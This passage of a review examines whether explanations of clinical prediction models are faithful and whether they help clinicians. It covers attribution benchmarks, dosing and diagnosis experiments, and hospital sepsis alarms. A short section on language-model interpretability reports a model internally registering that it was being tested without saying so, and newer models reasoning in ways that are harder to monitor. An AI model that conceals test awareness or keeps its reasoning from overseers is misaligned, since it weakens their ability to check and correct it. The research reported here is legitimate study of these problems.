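LIME, one of the six methods, fits a small linear model to the network's predictions for altered versions of one patient's data. DeepLIFT works backwards through the layers, comparing each artificial neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline patient. GIM adjusts the gradients to allow for parts of a network that compensate when another part changes. Gradient-weighted attention, which Fan and colleagues call Chefer after its inventor, combines the attention weights with gradients that measure how strongly the output depends on those weights. It works only on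 networks with attention, so it appears in only six pairings.

| Method | Better than random highlighting | Better than integrated gradients | Estimated time for 137,778 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | about 3 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | just over 40 hours |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 300 hours |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | not stated |
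| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | not stated |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 64 hours |

Random highlighting scored better than LIME in three of the nine pairings, and better than DeepLIFT in three. All three of DeepLIFT's failures involved networks with attention. LIME's results are especially worrying because it is one of the best-known explanation methods. A hospital using it could be showing doctors highlights less faithful than random ones, and the doctors couldn't tell from the display.

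Gradient-weighted attention did best overall. It scored better than KernelSHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT in five of six pairings each. The exception was the transformer that predicted length of stay, which was only 24% accurate, compared with 58 to 59% for the other two networks. Gradient-weighted attention's lead over integrated gradients is less secure. It won four of six pairings, and an equally good method would win at least that many by chance about a third of the time. The nine pairings also share patients and network designs, and all the data came from one hospital.

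Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible and recommend against using them on deep clinical models. That is reasonable for auditing a whole population, but 300 hours for 137,778 patients is only about eight seconds each, which a doctor who wants to understand one alarm could wait. LIME may also have done worse because it had only 200 altered versions of each patient's data to learn from. Fan and colleagues reply that using fewer samples to save time makes the explanations less faithful, which suggests that more samples might have helped LIME but would have taken even longer.

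They also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain, and say that this doesn't harm performance, but their figures show a small loss. With the attention layer, StageNet's AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis, although another measure of accuracy for death rose slightly. The change may still be worthwhile, but these drops in AUC are about as large as the biggest leads that deep networks have over boosted trees in intensive care.

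These results do not overturn Jain and Wallace's conclusion, because Fan and colleagues tested attention weights only in combination with gradients. The gradients add information that plain weights lack. In the three-hour example, they would show that moving weight from one hour to another barely affects the prediction. Fan and colleagues also measured the networks' output on altered records without retraining the networks, so records that no real patient could have may have influenced every score in the table.

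### A different test gives a different ranking

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, tested explanation methods by deletion with retraining. They trained five deep networks to predict death, using 164 kinds of input from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays. For each explanation method, they deleted the top-ranked 10% of inputs, then 20%, and so on, retraining every time. They averaged the accuracy over these steps, so a lower average means the method ranked the informative inputs higher.

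On the most accurate network, an LSTM with attention, deleting inputs at random gave a score of 0.669, where lower is better. Deleting them by plain attention weight gave 0.533, so the weights carried some information, but integrated gradients did better at 0.465. Shapley values gave 0.668, almost the same as random deletion, although Fan and colleagues had found them better than random in every pairing.

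The contradiction may come from the retraining or from the details of the calculation. Meng and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from a sample of random orders, and for most methods they filled removed inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. Small choices mattered in their study. Of the two methods that replace inputs with a baseline and record how the output changes, the one that replaced single inputs scored 0.408, the second-best result, while the one that replaced blocks of neighbouring inputs scored 0.684, worse than random. "SHAP" or "occlusion" on a product label therefore gives a buyer little assurance, because good and bad implementations can have the same name.

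The best method, ArchDetect, scored 0.382. It inserts one of the patient's values into an otherwise blank record and measures how much the prediction changes. In the lactate example, it would detect the 10 points that lactate adds alone and the 5 that pressure adds alone, but not the 20 that are added only when both are present. A method can therefore score best in a deletion test and still miss interactions, because the test only measures how well the method ranks the inputs.

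Meng and colleagues also found that when ArchDetect ranked inputs by importance, any two of their networks shared at least 40 of the top 50. They treat this as a sign that the method works, because there should be only one true set of important inputs. There may be one such set for the disease, but networks can reach similar accuracy using different inputs. Lactate was in the top 50 only for the best of the five networks. If the explanations were faithful, the networks did differ in how much they relied on lactate, which would be useful for a buyer to know.

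### Checking explanations against what went wrong

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, compared explanations with an outside standard. Their models predicted which adults on the general wards of an Australian hospital would set off a red-flag alert within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation, set off each alert, so the team could check whether the explanation ranked that measurement first.

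In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2023 preprint by Brankovic and colleagues, Shapley values matched the trigger in 48% of correct predictions from boosted trees and 69% of those from a neural network. A method that traces the neural network's prediction back through its layers matched in 73%. In many of the mismatches, the top-ranked input was an administrative fact such as length of stay. Without those cases, the figures were 75 to 80%. The team concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may offer useful hints and help developers find faults.

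That advice is sensible, but the mismatches do not prove that the explanations were unfaithful. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, an explanation that ranked it first was correct about the model, and the model itself had missed the coming fall in oxygen. The study also did not compare the explanations with a simple baseline, such as a display that always names oxygen. If most alerts concerned oxygen, that display would score well without explaining anything.

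In the same study, all the methods agreed on the top input in 84% of cases for the ward patients, but on the top two in only 20% and on the top three in less than 3%. In a second set of records, used to predict children's readmission to hospital, they agreed on the top input in 55% of cases. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because breathing rate and oxygen saturation often worsen together and would lead a doctor to the same conclusion. Still, if a display lists five reasons, another method would probably have left out several of them.

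Lists of important variables seem steadier when they cover whole populations. In *Translating Machine Learning Interpretability into Clinical Insights for ICU Mortality Prediction*, Liao and Aagaard (2025) explained two tree-based models that predict death, using data from 131,051 admissions to American ICUs. Lactate, arterial pH and body temperature remained important whichever model, dataset or explanation method they used. Presumably, averaging over thousands of patients smooths out the disagreements. The resulting list is more useful to a developer than to a doctor treating one patient.

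In three of the four attribution rankings for the Australian ward models, the number of recorded vital signs was among the top five inputs. Nurses record more vital signs when they are worried about a patient, so this is evidence that the models relied partly on staff behaviour. Attribution could reveal this because the models had a separate input for the count.

### Reading a network from the inside

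Attribution methods relate a network's inputs to its output but don't describe the steps in between. Researchers can also study the network's internal values. With an LSTM, they could record its memory cells for thousands of children and look for a combination that tracks a change such as falling blood pressure. Because a network can hold information without using it, they would then have to change that combination and check that the predicted risk moved as expected.

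The largest efforts of this kind study general language models rather than clinical ones, and some of the teams have changed course. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is optimistic about studying mechanisms directly, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Understanding most neurons one by one would still not fully explain how they combine to produce a particular prediction.

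*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer approach that translates a language model's internal activity into sentences. The method trains one language model to describe another's internal numbers in words, and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have kept much of the information. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its main findings by other means.

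Hospitals cannot simply apply this to an LSTM, because both translators begin as copies of the language model under study, and a copy of a network trained only on heart rates and blood tests could not read or write text. Clinical networks do have the advantage of being far smaller than the leading language models. The layer sizes of the LSTM that Ho and colleagues studied imply about 860,000 weights, and the Massachusetts transformer that Lyu and colleagues tested has 79 million. But a small network can still be hard to interpret. Designers who need to know what a memory cell represents can decide that when they design the network, as Rahman and colleagues did by giving each measurement its own cell.

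### Written reasons from language models

A language model that reads a patient's chart may reach its answer in one way and justify it in another, even when its written reasons sound like a colleague's and seem to be the explanation doctors have been asking for. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are not about medical charts, but if they carry over, the written reasons will cover less of what produced the answer as models improve.

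Researchers can test what a language model relies on without trusting its explanations. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients with different ages, sexes, races and levels of creatinine, and asked three models to estimate how well each patient's kidneys filtered blood. They fitted a standard kidney formula to the answers. Doctors used to apply a formula that raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment medical experts have since rejected. GPT-4 raised it by 15.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.8%. If GPT-4 estimated 60 for a white patient, it would typically estimate 69 for a Black patient with identical results, which could make failing kidneys look healthier than they are.

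Those three models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work on any model. It could reveal that a model used race when its written rationale mentions age and creatinine but not race. However, the team had to suspect that the models used race in order to include it, and a formula fitted to thousands of answers describes a model's average behaviour, not its reason for one prediction. The team also drew each patient's values independently of one another, so some of the invented patients in their larger experiment, on heart disease with 20 inputs, were probably as implausible as the ones that deletion creates.

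A rationale can be worth reading even if it doesn't show what the model used, because a doctor can check whether it is true of the patient, as she would check a colleague's reasons.

### What would count as success

Ho and colleagues say there is no hard truth with which to compare explanations of a network trained on real records. Researchers could create one by adding a meaningless column, such as a bed number, and altering the training records so that it reveals which patients died. Once they had confirmed that the network relied on the bed number, a faithful explanation method would have to rank it first for the patients whose predictions depended on it. The method should give the bed number no weight in a network trained without that alteration. It should also give different results for a network with random, untrained weights, but *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for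 Brain Tumor Analysis* notes that saliency maps from untrained networks have looked much like those from trained ones.

A harder test would suit intensive care better. Researchers could arrange the records so that the time of a lactate order, but not the result, predicts death, then check whether the explanation method attributes the risk to the order. They could also build two networks that behave like the two models in the lactate example and see whether doctors can tell from the display which network would respond more to a change in blood pressure.

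On ordinary networks, the explanation should let someone forecast how the prediction will change when one measurement changes. Researchers could take the new values from real patients who are otherwise similar, to avoid combinations of measurements that no patient could have. They should report how often the forecasts are badly wrong as well as the average error, because a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is one of the exceptions. None of the studies above meets this standard. Their results justify using integrated gradients or gradient-weighted attention to search a model for faults, if anything suspicious is then tested, but they do not justify treating the share of a single patient's prediction credited to each input as an account of how the model reached it.

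Brankovic and colleagues set stricter requirements for explanations that guide treatment. Different kinds of model should agree on which inputs are important, changing those inputs should change the prediction, and real patients should respond as the changed prediction implies. The last requirement goes beyond faithfulness to the model. An explanation of the pneumonia network could have shown accurately that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor who acted on it would still have sent high-risk patients home.

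## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

A faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians a model's advice with and without an explanation. Many measured what clinicians thought of the explanation or how closely they followed the advice, but neither measure shows whether the decisions were right.

### Liking, trusting, following and being right

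Explanations help patients only if doctors follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A doctor may like an explanation because it is clear, say that it makes her trust the model (in any of Lipton's senses), and follow the model more closely without relying on it appropriately.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Researchers often measure reliance with this formula:

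weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the model recommends 300 ml and she settles on 150 ml, she has moved 50 ml of the 200 ml difference, so the weight is 50 / 200 = 0.25. A high weight is desirable only if the recommended dose was sensible.

Clinicians who follow a model's advice can still make the wrong decision. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no advice for 80 of 100 patients, and an explanation makes all of its advice more persuasive, including the wrong advice for the other 20.

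| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows right advice (80 patients) | 72 | 76 |
| Doctor follows wrong advice (20 patients) | 5 | 16 |
| Total agreement with the model | 77 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 15 = 87 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With the explanation, the doctor agrees with the model on 15 more patients but makes 7 fewer correct decisions, so a researcher who measured only agreement would report that the explanation helped. The doctor has nearly stopped catching the model's mistakes, and as a result the two together no longer do better than the model alone.

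### Doses for sepsis

Doctors treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid and vasopressor to give. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. A system called the AI Clinician recommends doses using reinforcement learning, which searches past records for the actions that led to the best outcomes. The system sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 dose combinations for each state.

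Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI's advice on 86 intensive care doctors, who each prescribed both drugs for 16 patients described on a screen. The doctors saw only the record for some patients. For others, they also saw other doctors' prescriptions, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the most important inputs.

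Doctors who saw the plain AI advice prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the record. For doctors who also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85 ml an hour. The difference in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation. The advice therefore affected prescriptions, but the explanation had no detectable additional effect. The team measured the size of each difference regardless of its direction, so part of each figure is probably ordinary variation between doctors.

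Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the AI's doses more closely than the other doctors did. The usefulness ratings were low, at about 2 out of 5, and several doctors said the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the list may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or that the advice without an explanation had already persuaded every doctor it could.

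Because the correct doses were unknown, this experiment could measure only how closely doctors followed the advice. If an explanation led them to accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad, the average change in dose might stay the same.

Sivaraman and colleagues used a retrained version of the same system in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. They chose moments when the AI's advice differed from the most common choice of past clinicians. The clinicians received no advice for the first patient and advice in words for the second. For the third, the team added a chart of Shapley values for five inputs. For the fourth, they replaced that chart with one showing alternative treatments and how often clinicians had chosen each.

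On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the Shapley chart than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the AI's full recommendation about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% without any advice. That difference is about two decisions, since they made only 24 with each display. The displays also came in a fixed order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the better ratings.

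The Shapley chart showed why the computer had assigned the patient to one of the 750 states. It did not show why a particular treatment was best for patients in that state, which was what the clinicians wanted to know. One clinician could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors, and reasonably went against the AI.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, depending on how confident they were in their own judgment, and two always took at least part of the advice. The negotiators found the AI the most useful, though many of their decisions would count as rejections in a simple tally of agreement.

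### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

Researchers at Imperial College London came closer to measuring appropriate reliance by writing the advice themselves and making some of it dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care room, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two called for far too much or too little of a drug. The screen showed four kinds of explanation with every recommendation.

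The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation is not always a mistake, since another dose may be just as good. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones, but in about half of those cases they had asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have exposed the error. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors might catch fewer of a real system's errors.

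Eye-tracking glasses also recorded the gaze of half the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that these 19 doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few doctors. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

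Most doctors probably recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they had just planned, and had little need to know why the AI had suggested it. But every doctor saw the explanations, so nobody can tell whether they would have caught fewer errors without them. Looking at an explanation is also an imperfect measure of using it, because a doctor may need only one glance at a list to reject it.

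### A biased model and its heatmaps

A larger experiment tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model, though its participants worked on general wards, not in intensive care. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was assigned three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

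| Advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas well outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

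With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

If these estimates are accurate, and a clinician sees sound predictions for four patients in five and biased ones for the fifth, accuracy without heatmaps would rise by an average of 0.8 × 2.9 − 0.2 × 11.3 = 0.06 percentage points. The biased predictions would cancel almost all of the model's benefit. With heatmaps, the average gain would be 0.8 × 4.4 − 0.2 × 9.1 = 1.7 points. Removing the bias before installing the model would raise accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps.

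Heatmaps may also be harder to interpret than explanations of intensive care predictions would be. A clinician has to infer from highlighted bones that the model is relying on age, whereas an attribution list for a hospital record could name age directly. A bias that came from which tests staff ordered would still be just as hard to spot.

### Results from other specialties

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap accompanied the prediction. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant; the heatmap produced no significant further gain.

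In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants with AI support detected 60 to 62% of infections on average, compared with 10% when they used a standard prediction rule. One of the three groups with AI support saw only how well the model performs, and it did about as well as the two groups that saw explanations. This suggests that the improvement came from the AI's advice rather than from the explanations, which the title credits.

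Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when the model also showed similar parts of earlier images, but this further drop was not significant. The team counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% when the model also showed parts of earlier images, but this rise was not significant.

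Clinicians varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less so. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, unlike the intensive care doctors Nagendran and colleagues studied. Ten people are too few to settle which pattern is usual, but an explanation with no average effect may still help some doctors and mislead others.

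Ghassemi and Babic worry that explanations make doctors overconfident, and there is some evidence for this. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a tool on 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The tool charted each patient's risk, listed the main inputs and added a summary written by a language model. The clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy did not change. The study tested the tool as a whole, so something other than the explanations may have made the clinicians more confident.

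Evidence on whether explanations make people follow bad advice is mixed. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' choices worse. In the experiment on respiratory failure, by contrast, clinicians using the biased models were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without them.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

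*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for an LSTM that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and doctors from critical care and hospital medicine each reviewed five patients.

The attribution display used integrated gradients. A counterfactual showed changes that would bring the patient below the high-risk threshold, such as a slower pulse and breathing rate, less need for oxygen and a higher blood pressure. A rule gave conditions that would almost guarantee the prediction whatever the other values were, for example a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a pulse above 92 and any extra oxygen.

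The clinicians rated their agreement with statements about each display from −2 to +2. Attribution averaged 0.54 for increasing their trust in the prediction, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attribution also scored highest for understanding the model, by about 0.2 points. On average, clinicians changed the rank of fewer than one of the five signs they considered most important after seeing an explanation. Nearly half wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and most preferred short versions.

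Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attribution first. This is reasonable advice for making a display popular, but they did not test whether any display improved decisions. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they appeared to be. More trust therefore always counted as better, so a display that increased trust in every prediction, right or wrong, would have scored very well.

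They also did not test whether clinicians understood the model, for instance by asking them to predict its response to a new blood pressure. Attribution shares do not show what that response would be, while counterfactuals give some indication. Clinicians may have felt that they understood the model best when they saw attribution shares, even though these gave them less information about how it would behave.

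### What doctors say they want

Interview studies have since examined Lipton's questions about what doctors would reject, what they want instead and whether a prediction model could provide it. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care staff had to imagine an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about.

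The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had driven the alarm, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify to colleagues and families how they responded. They also asked how certain the model was, how the patient's course over time had affected the prediction, and what information the model lacked, such as part of the medical history. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. When time was short, they saw little use in Lipton's suggestion of showing doctors similar past patients.

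All ten said they would keep using a model only if it continued to be right about their own patients. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units. They expected explanations to matter most when a tool was new, a case was complicated or the user was inexperienced, and to matter less once they knew the tool's record.

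The Australian team also showed clinicians correct alarms for which two explanation methods gave different reasons. The disagreement did not trouble them much, because they would go to the bedside whatever reasons came with the alarm. That makes sense for an alarm meant mainly to prompt an examination, but the same response would be less reassuring if the model were recommending a drug dose. The team also did not show them any false alarms with plausible reasons.

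Doctors say they would not accept a model that is often wrong about their patients or raises too many false alarms, which answers Lipton's first question. Theilen and colleagues asked in their survey about reproducing a system's rule. In these interviews, clinicians could describe what they needed, and they asked for the main reasons rather than the calculation.

Instead, they mostly want information that they can check against the patient. Clinicians in other interviews also wanted to see uncertainty and trends. Those in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* wanted trends and an account of missing inputs, though they did not share the Toronto group's concern with trust. The psychologists interviewed in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) valued charts of the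 model's uncertainty, but would rely on the model only for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview.

A prediction model can provide some of this. Its developers can list its inputs, estimate its certainty and report where it performs badly without using post-hoc explanations. If the model is a deep network, they do need a post-hoc explanation to give the main reasons for a particular alarm, and those reasons are only useful to the extent that the method is faithful to the model. Some of the Australian clinicians also wanted alarms to include the likely cause, such as sepsis, but a network trained only to predict deterioration has not learned to diagnose the cause. Eleven of the clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* wanted more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound scan or from raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help, and an explanation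 cannot supply findings that the model never had.

The interviewees were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The Toronto team chose clinicians who already knew about machine learning, and the Australian team began with its own collaborators. The interviewees were also describing what they expected to do, and the prescribing experiments give good reason to doubt those expectations.

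### From written cases to real shifts

Most of the experiments used written cases, which let researchers show many clinicians the same patient with different displays. In the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors spent less than 90 seconds on each case. They could not examine the patient, give a little fluid and wait to see the effect, or ask a nurse what had changed. They may have relied on the AI more than they would at work because they had so little other information.

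Other features of these experiments probably made clinicians more careful than usual. The doctors in the mock ward had no other patients and no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. A third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe. On a real unit, a doctor who has seen fifty sensible recommendations in a row may hardly look at the next one. Explanations might help more there by making her pause, or she might stop reading them within a week, but an hour-long experiment is too short to find out.

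Behaviour in a simulation is still better evidence than a questionnaire. The intensive care doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed explained advice or how much they looked at the explanations. Ratings are useful because doctors may switch off a display they find confusing. But a hospital that chooses a sepsis model because its staff liked the explanations knows very little about whether they will catch the model's mistakes.

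### A trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would run one model in many intensive care units and vary only what staff see with an alarm. Staff in one group of units would see the risk alone, those in a second would also see the explanation, and those in a third would see the risk with a short statement of how often such alarms prove correct in similar patients. The third group would test whether the explanation is better than information about reliability. Each unit should use one display for several months before switching to another, in random order, because doctors who saw explanations for only some patients would apply what they learned to the rest.

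Doctors who had not treated the patients, and did not know which display the staff had seen, would later use the full records to judge whether each alarm was right and whether the response was appropriate. The main results would be the share of correct alarms that staff acted on and the share of wrong alarms that they overrode. If the explanation led staff to override more of the wrong alarms without acting on fewer of the correct ones, its defenders would be right about that model. If staff acted on more alarms of both kinds, the explanation would have persuaded them to follow the model more often without helping them tell correct alarms from wrong ones.

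If staff override 70% of wrong alarms and the explanation raises this to 80%, researchers would need about 290 wrong alarms in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to allow for decisions within one unit tending to be alike. Wrong alarms are common enough in sepsis prediction for this to be feasible. Showing a difference in deaths would take far more patients, but the trial should still record deaths and treatment delays in case an explanation does harm.

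The trial should also follow patients who trigger no alarm. An explanation that appears only with an alarm cannot help a doctor notice a septic patient the model has missed. If the screen instead shows a low risk with reassuring reasons, it might lead her to ignore her own suspicion. The researchers should therefore count how often staff delay treatment for missed septic patients under each display.

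## Can testing and monitoring stand in for understanding?

Hospitals already use opaque prediction models, so the case for testing no longer has to rely on London's comparison with aspirin and lithium. Most of the evidence comes from sepsis alarms in emergency departments and on general wards, where patients are usually less ill than in intensive care.

### How Duke's staff came to trust a deep network

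Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each adult in Duke University Hospital's emergency department is to develop sepsis. It combines a recurrent network with a statistical method that estimates values between measurements. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe how they built and introduced it. They did not try to explain the network's predictions because, they reasoned, experts often disagree about who has sepsis, nobody fully understands how it develops, and American rules promote the same treatment whatever the cause.

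An earlier alarm at the hospital had failed. For some patients it popped up more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of its messages. The team therefore sent the new alarms to a specialist nurse, who watched them on a tablet. When a patient's risk score passed 60%, the nurse phoned the emergency doctor. Only the doctor could decide whether to treat the patient for sepsis. About one in five of these high-risk alarms was correct.

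The team trained the network on Duke's own records, because the doctors expected a local model to work better there. Four clinical experts then tried it for three months, during which its predictions did not affect care. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met every month to address complaints, and an outside board monitored safety. The builders stayed responsible for the software after launch. They also set improvement targets in advance and discussed switching the tool off if it missed them. A one-page sheet, modelled on a drug label, gives the network's AUC, warns that it is not interpretable and advises against using it in intensive care without further evaluation.

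The nurses began reading the patient's chart before phoning the doctor so that they could answer questions, a step nobody had planned. Doctors at Duke therefore still got explanations, but these came from the chart and the nurse's judgement instead of from the network. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision must be explainable even if the model's output is not, and that getting from the output to the decision takes a lot of work. In interviews, intensive care staff likewise ask for reasons they can check against the patient.

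The evidence for the staff's trust comes from the team's own experience and from an independently funded anthropologist, who carried out 27 interviews and watched staff at work for more than 30 hours. Staff may have believed the model too readily at first, but they adjusted with experience. It is less clear whether patients benefited. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that completion of the recommended sepsis treatment steps within three hours has doubled at the hospital. This measures care rather than survival, and a rival team writing in 2024 knew of no published results on how Sepsis Watch patients fared.

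### Fewer deaths after COMPOSER

That rival team works at the University of California San Diego, which began using a deep learning model for sepsis, called COMPOSER, in its two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before with 1,152 from the five months after. Using data from the earlier patients, the team forecast that 11.4% of the later patients would have died without the model. The actual figure was 9.5%, a difference of 22 lives. The team put the probability of such a result by chance at 1.4%.

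However, the death rate before the alarm was 10.3%, so the raw figures fell by only 0.8 points, which is small enough to be chance. The other 1.1 points of the 1.9-point benefit come from the forecast that deaths would have risen without the alarm. A rise is plausible, because the alarm period ran from December to April and septic patients tend to do worse in winter, but the result depends heavily on whether the forecast was right.

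The alarm may also have changed who counted as septic. Patients counted only if staff had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, and the number of such patients rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alarm led staff to diagnose mild cases they would once have missed, the death rate would fall even if the alarm saved nobody. If all of the extra patients, about 110, were mild cases and survived, they would bring a death rate of 11.4% among the others down to 10.3% overall, which would account for 1.1 of the 1.9 points. The extra diagnoses probably had a much smaller effect than this, since the typical organ failure score and lactate were the same in both periods, and winter brings more infections anyway.

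Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although both used the same network. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison hospital over the same months and did not study harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

COMPOSER is also weak evidence that doctors and nurses can do without explanations, because its alarm showed nurses the main factors behind the model's prediction. Nobody has tested the alarm without them. As at Duke, the alarm went to nurses, who said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases. Each nurse received fewer than two alarms a month, which may have mattered as much as anything the alarm displayed.

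### TREWS and the patients whose alarms went unanswered

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alarm. In a 2022 study of 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals, Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Gao and colleagues note that the typical first antibiotic order also came 1.85 hours sooner in that group.

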